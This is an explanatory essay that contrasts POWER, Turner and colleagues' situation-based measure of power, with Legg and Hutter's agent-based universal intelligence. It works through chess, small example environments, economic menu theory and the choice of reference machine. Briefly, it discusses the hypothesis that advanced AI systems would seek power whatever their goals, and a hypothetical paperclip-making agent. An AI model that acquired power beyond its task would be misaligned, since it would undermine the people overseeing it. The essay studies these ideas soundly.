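# Two ways of averaging over goals: what a situation offers and what an agent achieves

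## Agents, situations and goals

Power and intelligence are both, loosely speaking, abilities to get what one wants, and AI researchers have tried to define each of them mathematically. Two of these definitions are worded almost alike. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Both definitions produce a number by averaging over many goals, but the first number, written POWER, scores a situation, while the second, universal intelligence, scores an agent.

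Both definitions use the word "ability", which makes this difference easy to miss. Turner and colleagues illustrate power with money, which helps with many goals, and physical restraint, which hinders most of them. Gaining money or being handcuffed changes a person's circumstances but not her intelligence. The formal definition of POWER therefore assigns it to a state of the world and assumes that whoever is in that state will make the best possible use of it. Legg and Hutter instead started from ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists such as Alfred Binet and David Wechsler. They drew from these the idea of an individual who succeeds at varied goals across varied problems, including ones she could not have foreseen.

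Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player at the service line with ball and racquet, and an equally trained player miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability, because only she can serve here and now. Universal intelligence resembles a general ability, since a brilliant agent keeps its score even when locked in a box. POWER is closer to what the psychologist J. J. Gibson called an affordance, such as the walkability of a trail, which belongs to the trail and not to any one walker. It is less like a specific ability, because a specific ability requires a trained player and POWER ignores training.

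Kittle points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that writers on free will sometimes confuse two senses of "general" ability, one that a person keeps even without an opportunity to use it and one that covers a wide range of circumstances. Universal intelligence is general in both senses. POWER has a third kind of breadth, the range of goals within reach of a single starting point.

### The basic terms, in chess

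Chess illustrates the technical terms. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here a position on the board. An *action* is a legal move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, so a player's habits and skill make up a policy. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For the ordinary goal of winning, the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, given only at the end of the game.

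*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) models chess as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards). In such a process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. The simplest way to include the opponent is to treat her as part of the environment, so that her reply is part of what happens after the player's move.

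Many tasks give rewards repeatedly and never end, so we need a way to compare early rewards with late ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are about 900 and 936, so which agent does better depends on how much weight distant rewards get. The usual method is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Discounting is not needed for chess, because its games end.

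The *attained value* of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from following it from a given state under a given reward function. The *optimal value* is the highest attained value of any policy for the same state and reward function. The *shortfall*, which the technical literature also calls regret, is the optimal value minus the attained value.

Suppose a grandmaster and a beginner each take over the same position, against the same opponent and with the same goal of winning. The optimal value is the same for both, since it depends on the position, the opponent and the goal, but the values they attain differ, perhaps enormously.

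The optimal value is known for every chess position with six or fewer pieces, because computers have solved them all by working backwards from positions where the game is over. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses these solutions to judge human moves, counting a move as a blunder if it worsens the result that perfect play by both sides would bring. The data include 24.6 million moves from these positions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by strong tournament players. Players with higher ratings blundered less often.

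The position also mattered, by one comparison more than skill. Anderson and colleagues gave each position a "blunder potential", the share of its legal moves that are blunders. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a drop of 600 rating points, a vast difference in strength. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 in positions at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's performance by their personal qualities and overlooking their situations.

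Blunder potential is the error rate of one particular agent, a player who moves at random, so it does not measure what a position offers. Suppose two positions are both certain wins with perfect play, but one has a single winning move among twenty and the other has nineteen. Their optimal values are equal, but their blunder potentials are 0.95 and 0.05. A measure of a situation can therefore depend on an assumption about the agent.

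Narayanan and colleagues compared two kinds of advice for a chess player who gets help on only one move. The first was the move recommended by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, which assumes near-perfect play afterwards. The second was the move with the best expected result if a human of the player's own rating carried on. Across half a million positions, simulated players won more often with the second kind of advice at every rating from 800 to 2400. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 2 per cent for the weakest players and around 0.3 per cent for the strongest.

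The simulated players came from a model of human play, so these results call for some caution. In a follow-up with 20 real players and 600 games, the advantage held below a rating of 2000 but vanished among the strongest players, even though the experimenters had picked positions where their model predicted a large gain for everyone. So the best position to head for can depend on who has to play it. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal (2026)* similarly reports that some positions chess programs rate as level give human players lopsided results, and that this pattern recurs across separate rating bands. Most of the paper's other checks re-divide the same month of games, so they add less independent support than the same number of checks on new games would.

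In chess everything is on the board, so a shortfall comes from failing to work out what one could in principle see, but a shortfall can also come from missing information. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each in turn. She wins the note if she says "Yes". By the thirteenth round any sensible player says "Yes" without hesitation, and this time the questioner shoots her. The optimal policy is to say "No" in round thirteen, and optimal value makes no allowance for the player having no reason to do so. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player the intelligent one, and they argue that a good measure must reward her kind of choice on average over many environments, even if it is fatal in this one.

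### Three things that value depends on

Attained value therefore has three inputs and can be written as V(agent, situation, goal). Optimal value, V*(situation, goal), does not depend on the agent because it is the value achieved by the best of all policies.

The goal in ordinary chess is fixed, but the mathematics allows others. A player could try to force stalemate, promote a pawn to a knight, or lose as fast as possible, and each of these goals is a different reward function on the same board. Averaging over goals requires a *goal distribution*, which assigns each reward function a weight in the average.

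Suppose a chess player faces a given opponent from a given position, with three equally weighted goals: win, force stalemate, and promote a pawn to a knight. Each goal is worth 1 if the player achieves it and 0 otherwise. If the best possible policies for these goals succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the position's score is their average, 0.8, regardless of who plays it. A strong player who would manage 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 averages 0.7, an average shortfall of 0.1. A weak player who would manage 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 averages 0.3, a shortfall of 0.5. These figures don't measure how well either player would do in another position or another game, and an overall score for a player would require many more tests.

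| Measure | Held fixed | Averaged over | Policy that earns the score | In chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation measure (POWER) | The situation | Goals | The best possible one for each goal | This position, whoever plays it |
| Agent measure (universal intelligence) | The agent | Environments, each with its own goal | The agent's own | This player, across many games and tasks |
| Agent-in-situation measure | The agent and the situation | Goals | The agent's own for each goal | This player in this position |

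POWER adjusts the plain average, chiefly by leaving out the reward of the present state, which the agent cannot control. Universal intelligence covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight.

The agent-in-situation measure has a less settled name and history. Its motive is clear from an appendix in which Turner and colleagues concede that some policy has the reader choosing the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win. In a talk on the same subject, Turner, under his forum name TurnTrout, proposed a measure that depends on both the agent and its situation, namely how well one particular algorithm could pursue many goals from where it is.

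The measures also differ in how the agent receives the goal. POWER doesn't involve giving an agent a goal, because the calculation picks the best policy for each reward function. Legg and Hutter place the goal in the environment, which sends the agent a reward signal along with its observations, and the agent has to discover what earns the reward. They chose this because an agent with one built-in goal could be tested on that goal alone, and because many agents worth testing cannot understand an instruction. The agent-in-situation measure gives the agent each goal directly. Here "agent" has to mean something that turns a goal into a policy, because the same chess player plays quite differently when she wants to lose than when she wants to win.

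### Why average over goals

Averaging over goals is useful when an agent's goal is unknown, though it may seem odd for a chess player, whose goal is clear. Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify a dispute over whether highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power whatever their purposes, and those machines do not exist yet. Even a system's designers may know the environment where it will operate but not the exact reward function it will end up pursuing. A distribution over reward functions can express that ignorance. They add that their results do not depend on ignorance, since the results also apply to a distribution that puts all its weight on a single, known goal.

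Legg and Hutter had a different reason: success at one task is poor evidence of general ability. They observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the game, would be useless until engineers reworked it. A test of chess alone could not distinguish these two kinds of competence. On this view, success across a wide range of environments is part of what intelligence means, and the reason for including that range has little to do with uncertainty about what any particular agent wants.

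Both averages require a choice of weights over goals. At TurnTrout's talk a listener, habryka, objected that power might appear only under a very specific choice, since agents would care about switching themselves off if most of the weight fell on goals that favour being unable to act. The reply was that in a world with finitely many states one can treat all states alike by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution, and that this recovers the normal notion of power. This is a reasonable default, but it is still a choice, and the score of a situation or an agent always depends on the goals used to compute it.

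Arguments about AI use all three kinds of score, often calling any of them "power" or "capability". One argument holds that AI systems will seek power, another that a particular system is already dangerously capable, and some proposals aim to limit what AI systems can do or to protect what people can do. The scores can differ, just as a player's position in a game can be much better or worse than their skill would suggest. Which score does each of these arguments need, and what goes wrong when it uses a different one?

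## Scoring a situation by average optimal value

We often judge how well placed someone is without asking how clever she is. Turner and colleagues start from this kind of judgement. They treat power as an ability, which philosophers call the dispositional view. They use a state's optimal value under a reward function to measure how well that one goal can be achieved from that state.

Optimal value doesn't depend on the agent, so we can use it even when nobody can describe the agent. Two analysts who disagree about how capable a future system will be can still compute the same score. Optimal value also lets us compare positions. If a score mixed position with skill, a low score could mean a bad position or a bad player, and the chess blunders showed how easily people confuse the two.

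Optimal value is also the most that any agent can achieve, and an agent that keeps getting better at pursuing a goal gets closer to it. Turner and colleagues grant that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they point out that reinforcement learning research aims to bring policies closer to optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to policies that aren't optimal. On this view, a score based on optimal value describes what improving agents are approaching, and it doesn't need to be revised when a better agent is developed.

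This last argument is the most open to dispute, because a trained system may not be heading for the optimum of its reward function. Turner himself came to doubt the argument. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the same theory, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic account of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The optimal value can also be far higher than any real agent could achieve, as the lottery ticket showed. Neither objection affects the use of the definition to compare positions.

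### From average optimal value to POWER

Let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s under some reward function, R(s) the reward that this function assigns to s, and E the average over the goal distribution. The *average optimal value* of s is E[V*(s)]. To estimate it, one could draw many reward functions at random from this distribution, find the most reward any policy could collect from s under each, and average the results.

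For any policy and starting state, we can list how often the agent will be in each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t of a visit. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value. Each starting state therefore has a set of these lists, one for every policy, that depends only on the environment. The goal determines which list is best, and the value of that list is the starting state's optimal value for that goal.

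Turner and colleagues find two faults with average optimal value as a measure of power, and they correct both in their definition:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for being in s now. The agent is already there and can't change that, so this reward doesn't measure its control over the future. Suppose an agent in either of two waiting rooms must step out into the same corridor and can never return, and most goals reward being in the first room. The first room then has the higher average optimal value, but the two rooms have equal POWER because an agent leaving either one has the same future open to it. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the subtraction removes the same average reward from every state's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

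The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, corrects for the length of the future. The discounted visits on any list add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This total is 20 when γ is 0.95, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. As γ nears 1, the total grows without limit, and average optimal value tends to do the same, even for a state where the agent can do nothing. Once we drop the present step, the remaining weights γ + γ² + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor makes them sum to 1.

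So POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent would collect from the next step onwards if it followed the best policy for each goal. It is on the same scale as the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that it varies continuously with γ up to and including 1, so it has a definite value even for an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the near future. It cannot exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. A state reaches that maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

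Another of their results limits how much POWER can change when an agent makes a move it can undo. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This limit is 0.05 when γ is 0.95 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. An agent with a long horizon therefore loses little POWER by taking a step it can immediately reverse, and any large drop must come from a step that is hard or slow to reverse.

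### A worked example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states of a small environment. Their states have only symbols for names, but we can picture them as places in a building:

- In the *cell*, every action leaves the agent where it is.
- In the *study*, the agent can stay, or walk through to the library and stay there instead.
- At the *poolside*, the agent can stay or dive to the bottom of the pool, but after one step at the bottom it has to come up again.

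Each place gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. This represents complete ignorance about which places the agent's goal favours.

The cell has POWER 1/2. All of the agent's future reward comes from a single place, whatever the goal, and the reward there is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so it averages 1/2.

From the study, the best policy is to settle in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, so POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. Each draw falls below x with probability x, so both do with probability x², and the larger draw therefore averages 2/3. More generally, n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest point is at n/(n + 1) on average. This is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

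The poolside also offers two places, but the agent can settle in only one of them. At the next step it can be in the better of the two, worth 2/3 on average. At the step after that it will be at the poolside either way, because it has either stayed there or come up for air, and the poolside's reward averages 1/2. The same two steps then repeat for ever. The second step of each pair counts γ times as much as the first, so the weighted average is

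(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

For a very short-sighted agent, with γ near 0, only the next step matters, so the poolside and the study both score 2/3. As γ nears 1, the score falls to 7/12, or about 0.583. The table compares the two measures at two discount rates.

| Place | Average optimal value, γ = 0.95 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.95 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 10.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
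| Poolside | 11.6 | 58.3 | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| Study | 13.2 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both measures give the same order, but the cell's average optimal value rises fivefold between the two discount rates, even though the agent's position there is just as hopeless as before.

### Why more options can only help

In these calculations the agent knows its goal before it chooses. The calculation finds the best policy for each reward function separately, then averages the values of those policies. The study scores higher than the cell only because the agent can choose the room that suits its goal. If it had to choose a room before learning its goal, the study would score 1/2, the same as the cell, because each room is worth 1/2 on average.

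Adding an option never lowers a state's POWER if the old options remain, because for each goal the agent can take the new option if it is better and ignore it if it is worse. An extra option doesn't always raise POWER, either. From the study, the agent could also walk back and forth between the two rooms for ever, but this earns a reward between those of the two rooms, so it is never strictly better than settling in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and show that removing all of them leaves POWER unchanged.

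This separates POWER from measures that count how many outcomes are within reach. The best known of these is *empowerment*, the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a fixed number of steps later. In an environment without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about at that time. The study and the poolside have equal empowerment, because from each the agent could be in either of two places at any chosen future time. Empowerment does not reflect the fact that the agent must leave the bottom of the pool immediately.

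Turner and colleagues give similar cases, including one where a state's empowerment never settles as the horizon grows, because it depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. They accept that one could repair the measure, for instance by counting whole paths instead of end points, but think optimal value suits Markov decision processes better.

With uniform rewards, each further option adds less to POWER than the one before. A second place to settle adds 1/6, while a tenth adds only about 0.009. These figures depend heavily on the goal distribution. If instead each place independently has a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, one place gives a score of 0.01, two give 0.0199, and the tenth adds almost as much as the second. When most places are useless for most goals, a wide choice is therefore worth much more than a narrow one.

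When rewards are independent, POWER also depends on how finely we divide the situation into states. Suppose we describe the library as two states, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and the agent in the study can settle in either. The study now offers three lasting options, so its POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The agent's position hasn't improved, unless its goal really might concern the lamp. When we draw each state's reward separately, we assume that every distinction in the model could matter as much as any other, so the scores are only as meaningful as the list of states we chose.

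### Menus and future tastes

Economists reached much the same formula decades earlier from a different problem. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later. Suppose a diner is booking a table for next week. One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. She is equally likely to want either dish, and a meal is worth 1 to her if it is what she wants on the night and 0.2 if it isn't. Each single-dish restaurant is then worth 0.6 to her on average, and the third is worth 1.

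If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best dish, and the combined menu could not be worth more than both of the others. Preferring the combined menu to each of the others therefore suggests that she is unsure of her future tastes. Kreps proved more generally that if a person's choices among menus meet certain conditions, including that she never ranks a menu below a smaller one contained in it, she behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the value of its best item under each taste.

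POWER replaces the menu with everything the agent could do from a state, and the future tastes with reward functions. The approach can also include uncertainty about the environment. Nehring (1999) extended it to choices that lead to an uncertain menu, and characterised the person who ranks these choices by the average value of the menu she will get. Turner and colleagues compare actions in the same way, by the average POWER of the states they might lead to. Whether the best policies take the actions that rank higher is a separate question.

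Kreps, however, infers tastes from choices, whereas POWER computes scores from a distribution over goals. The trouble economists have had with Kreps's inference reveals an unstated assumption in POWER. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing versions of Kreps's theory cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. In the restaurant example, a diner who thinks she will probably want fish may choose among menus in exactly the same way as one who thinks she would enjoy it more intensely. Sadowski separates tastes from beliefs by observing how a person's choices among menus change as she receives information.

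The same ambiguity affects an average over reward functions. Doubling every reward under one goal changes the ranking of states exactly as doubling that goal's weight would. Two researchers could agree that an agent is equally likely to want paperclips or postage stamps and still rank states differently, because one of them scores a perfect result for paperclips at 1 and the other scores it at 10. Averaging over goals therefore requires a decision about how much success at one goal counts relative to success at another. Drawing all rewards from 0 to 1 settles this by convention, which is reasonable when we know nothing about the goals but doesn't follow from facts about the environment.

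The economic literature also covers people for whom more options are worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enrich the choices in Kreps's model enough to make the set of possible future tastes essentially unique, and they allow a person to sometimes prefer commitment. For example, someone who is giving up alcohol may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve it. POWER can't represent this preference because it leaves out the actual agent and assumes an optimal policy, which is unaffected by temptation or the confusion of a long menu.

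### Rankings that survive a change of goals

The ranking of states depends on the goal distribution. If the only possible goal is to be in the cell, the cell has POWER 1, the maximum, and the study has 0. Turner and colleagues respond by proving which rankings hold for most rearrangements of any distribution. They take a distribution, form every version of it that differs only in which states get which rewards, and count the versions in which each of two states has more POWER than the other. Suppose the poolside has more POWER than the study in some version. Swapping the rewards of the poolside and the bottom of the pool with those of the study and the library gives a version in which the study has more, because the study offers a copy of everything the poolside offers and also lets the agent stay in the library. Each version that favors the poolside is therefore matched by a different one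 that favors the study, so the study has more POWER in at least as many versions as the poolside does, whatever the original distribution. "Most" here means only "at least as many for as against", so the two can tie. If each version is a single goal that rewards being in one place and nothing else, the study has more POWER for two goals (being in the study and being in the library), the poolside has more for two, and they are equal for the rest. The count also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some goals may be much more likely than others in practice, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

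## Scoring an agent by the average value it attains

POWER gives the study the same score regardless of which agent is in it, so we can't use it to judge which of two agents is more capable. Comparing a single result from each agent isn't enough either, because one may collect more reward only because it started in the study and the other in the cell. Duplicate bridge solves a similar problem by having different pairs of players play the same cards and comparing their results, so nobody gains from a lucky deal. If every agent faces the same environments, each from the beginning, any difference between their average attained values must come from their policies. This is the best reason to measure intelligence by what an agent does across many tasks.

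Such a measure can also cover very different kinds of agent. An IQ score compares a person with a population, and Legg and Hutter point out that a population of machines would be a poor standard because it changes whenever technology advances. They wanted an absolute scale based only on behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, apparently without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that an agent that succeeds across a huge range of environments has a remarkable ability, however it works inside.

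### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent's policy and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the value the agent attains in that environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

Legg and Hutter considered discounting the rewards in V but decided against it. With γ at 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever value of γ we choose, some tasks require planning further ahead. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines when its rewards arrive. One might give 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, while another gives nothing until step 10,000 and then gives 1.

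Averaging over environments also averages over goals, because each environment contains its own goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a right guess. A second environment could use the same coins but pay only for wrong guesses. The agent would see the same heads and tails in both, and could tell its goal only from the payments.

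Legg and Hutter acknowledge that relying on rewards has a drawback also found in experiments that train animals with food. An animal that fails may have been unable to do the task, or may never have found out what the task was. An agent's Υ score is lower in either case.

The remaining part of the formula is the weight, 2^(−K(μ)). There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment gets its weight from its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no short program. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about a millionth.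 The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps Υ between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. We think the person who answers 10 is reasoning well, but her way of reasoning works well on average only if simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, as the weighting makes them.

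Complexity here is different from difficulty. An extremely complex environment could give full reward whatever the agent does. It would have a low weight because it is complex, even though every agent would find it easy.

We can apply the formula to the twenty-banknote game, in which the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in round thirteen. Suppose a sensible player says "Yes" in every round she plays, and a superstitious player does the same except that he refuses the thirteenth note. Let the twenty notes be worth 1 in total, and count only the money. In an ordinary version with no gun, she gets 1 and he gets 0.95, so she is 0.05 ahead. In the deadly version, she collects twelve notes, worth 0.6, before she dies, and he again gets 0.95, so he is 0.35 ahead.

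The deadly game takes a longer program, though, because the program must specify the round and what happens in it. If the program is three bits longer, the deadly game has an eighth of the weight, and her loss there counts for about 0.044 against her gain of 0.05. If it is ten bits longer, her loss counts for 0.0003. There is also a mirror-image game, about as complex as the deadly one, in which the questioner shoots anyone who says "No" in round thirteen. So although her policy is fatal in one of the games, the sensible player gets the higher universal intelligence score, as Legg and Hutter intended.

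### How the example agents rank

Legg and Hutter check the formula by ranking some imaginary and real agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, at least among agents that aren't trying to fail. It still gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever it does.

The next agent keeps a table that records, for each observation it has seen, the average reward that followed each action. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. This crude method finds something to exploit in a great many environments, so Legg and Hutter place it above the random agent, and also above the chess computer Deep Blue.

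Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for an environment where one of two buttons always gives a reward is 20 bits long, and the shortest program for chess against a strong opponent is 500 bits long. The button game then has 2^480 (a 145-digit number) times the weight of chess. Perfect chess can add no more than 2^(−500) to Deep Blue's score. The table learner quickly finds the right button, which Deep Blue cannot do, and its advantage in this one trivial game outweighs everything Deep Blue can gain at chess. The same thing happens in countless other simple games.

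The table learner has weaknesses of its own. In one environment, an agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate between two actions, but the table learner can't learn to do this because it keeps no record of its previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two steps can learn it.

Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at each step. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns a large reward. The rewards shrink with time, and over any two steps, climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that adds up the next two will climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that having a longer memory and looking further ahead each raise an agent's score.

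These comparisons are plausible but unproven. An agent with a larger table needs more experience to fill it, so in some environments it will do worse than a simpler agent that learns faster. Legg and Hutter admit that for more complex agents it is usually hard to work out which scores higher. They are also unsure how humans would score, since human brains are largely specialised for information from human senses, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high.

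AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible Υ. This is because at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward across all computable environments, weighting each environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience so far. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

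### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which the formula represents with an idealised computer called the *reference machine*. If this machine resembles the language Lisp, for instance, environments built from lists have short programs and so count for more. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the measure's most worrying potential problem, and credit Bill Hibbard with highlighting it in 2009.

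Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the translator. This change is small relative to the complexity of a long string, but Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. Given the version of AIXI built for one reference machine, we can construct an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. A new reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and divide the remaining 0.1 per cent among all environments in their old proportions. On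 the new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Programs for the old machine need only about ten additional bits to run on the new one.

Leike and Hutter also prove a converse, that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, a version of AIXI built on the same machine will follow the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Since it never departs from the policy, it never finds out whether the punishment is real. If the policy is foolish, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on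 an ordinary reference machine.

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* whichever machine is used, meaning that no other agent does better in some environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else.

Legg and Hutter knew from the start that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add that AIXI would score well on any machine if agents could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would help with a trap that appears in nearly every sample, but Leike and Hutter's results are about agents that start without any practice. Leike and Hutter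 agree that their own machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. We could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

I think these results refute the claim that Υ is a single objective scale, but Υ is still usable as a family of scales, one for each reference machine. POWER similarly depends on the goal distribution. We can also choose the reference machine deliberately. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest measuring an environment's complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. Environments that resemble our world would then have shorter descriptions and so get more weight.

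### Estimating a score that cannot be computed

Since no program can calculate K, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness estimated something close to it, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated environments by writing random programs. If each bit is random, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n). Any particular short program is therefore more likely to appear than any particular long one, so the sample favors simple environments without anyone having to calculate K. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

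They used a language with eight basic instructions and added one that produces random symbols. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps between actions. A random bit in each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent acting at random would average zero. For most agents, each test used 10,000 programs.

These 2011 experiments mostly gave the expected results. When the agents had 100,000 steps in each environment, the order from worst to best was the random agent, one that recorded the average reward of each action but ignored its observations, three versions of a standard table-based method called Q-learning, and a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because its more elaborate model of the world took longer to learn. The ranking therefore depended on how much time the agents had. Under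 Υ, each environment determines that time, but a practical test has to fix it.

The order held when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference machine, such as using more symbols. They point out that they tried only one basic design, so this is limited evidence against worries about the choice of machine. The sample also contained many short programs, with almost 40 per cent having ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, while the researchers could not understand many of those with around 30.

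Legg and Veness also mention a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. The test's environments were small networks of states with random connections, and Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are well suited to such patterns. A person can evidently seem unintelligent when scored by her average over abstract environments if few of them involve anything she is good at.

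### Agents with a goal of their own

Sometimes we care about one kind of task rather than average performance, though a low score may seem right for Deep Blue, which can only play chess. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with none of the driving system's extensive knowledge of roads. Giving more weight to environments like ours would narrow this gap, but there is a further problem that no choice of weights can solve.

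An agent might want only to make paperclips and be able to learn any skill that helps it do so. If it doesn't care about the reward signal, it will make no effort in an environment that rewards solving mazes, even though it could solve them easily. Its universal intelligence may therefore be about as low as a random agent's. Leike and Hutter describe a more extreme case, a "twin sister" of AIXI that does everything possible to minimise its reward. It has the lowest score of any agent, even though it is as hard to design as AIXI, since reversing the rewards turns one into the other.

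Υ therefore measures ability only in agents that want the reward. Legg and Hutter say that if an agent doesn't apply its intelligence to a goal, nobody can observe that intelligence and it has no practical consequences. This is a fair answer for an agent that pursues nothing, but it doesn't cover the paperclip maker, whose success would be easy to see and could have enormous consequences.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that does cover this case, called *goal-directed intelligence*. It scores a policy by one goal at a time, and the goal need not come from a reward signal. Choose a goal and a set of prior beliefs about the environment, and work out how well the policy would be expected to do. Then find the cheapest policy that does at least as well, where the cost of a policy reflects its complexity. The score is

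g = cost of that cheapest policy − cost of describing the goal − cost of describing the beliefs

The agent's goal-directed intelligence is the highest g over all choices of goal and beliefs. If the goal and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls optimisation power. It ranks the policy against all the alternatives, with simpler alternatives counting for more, and it is high when very few of them perform as well.

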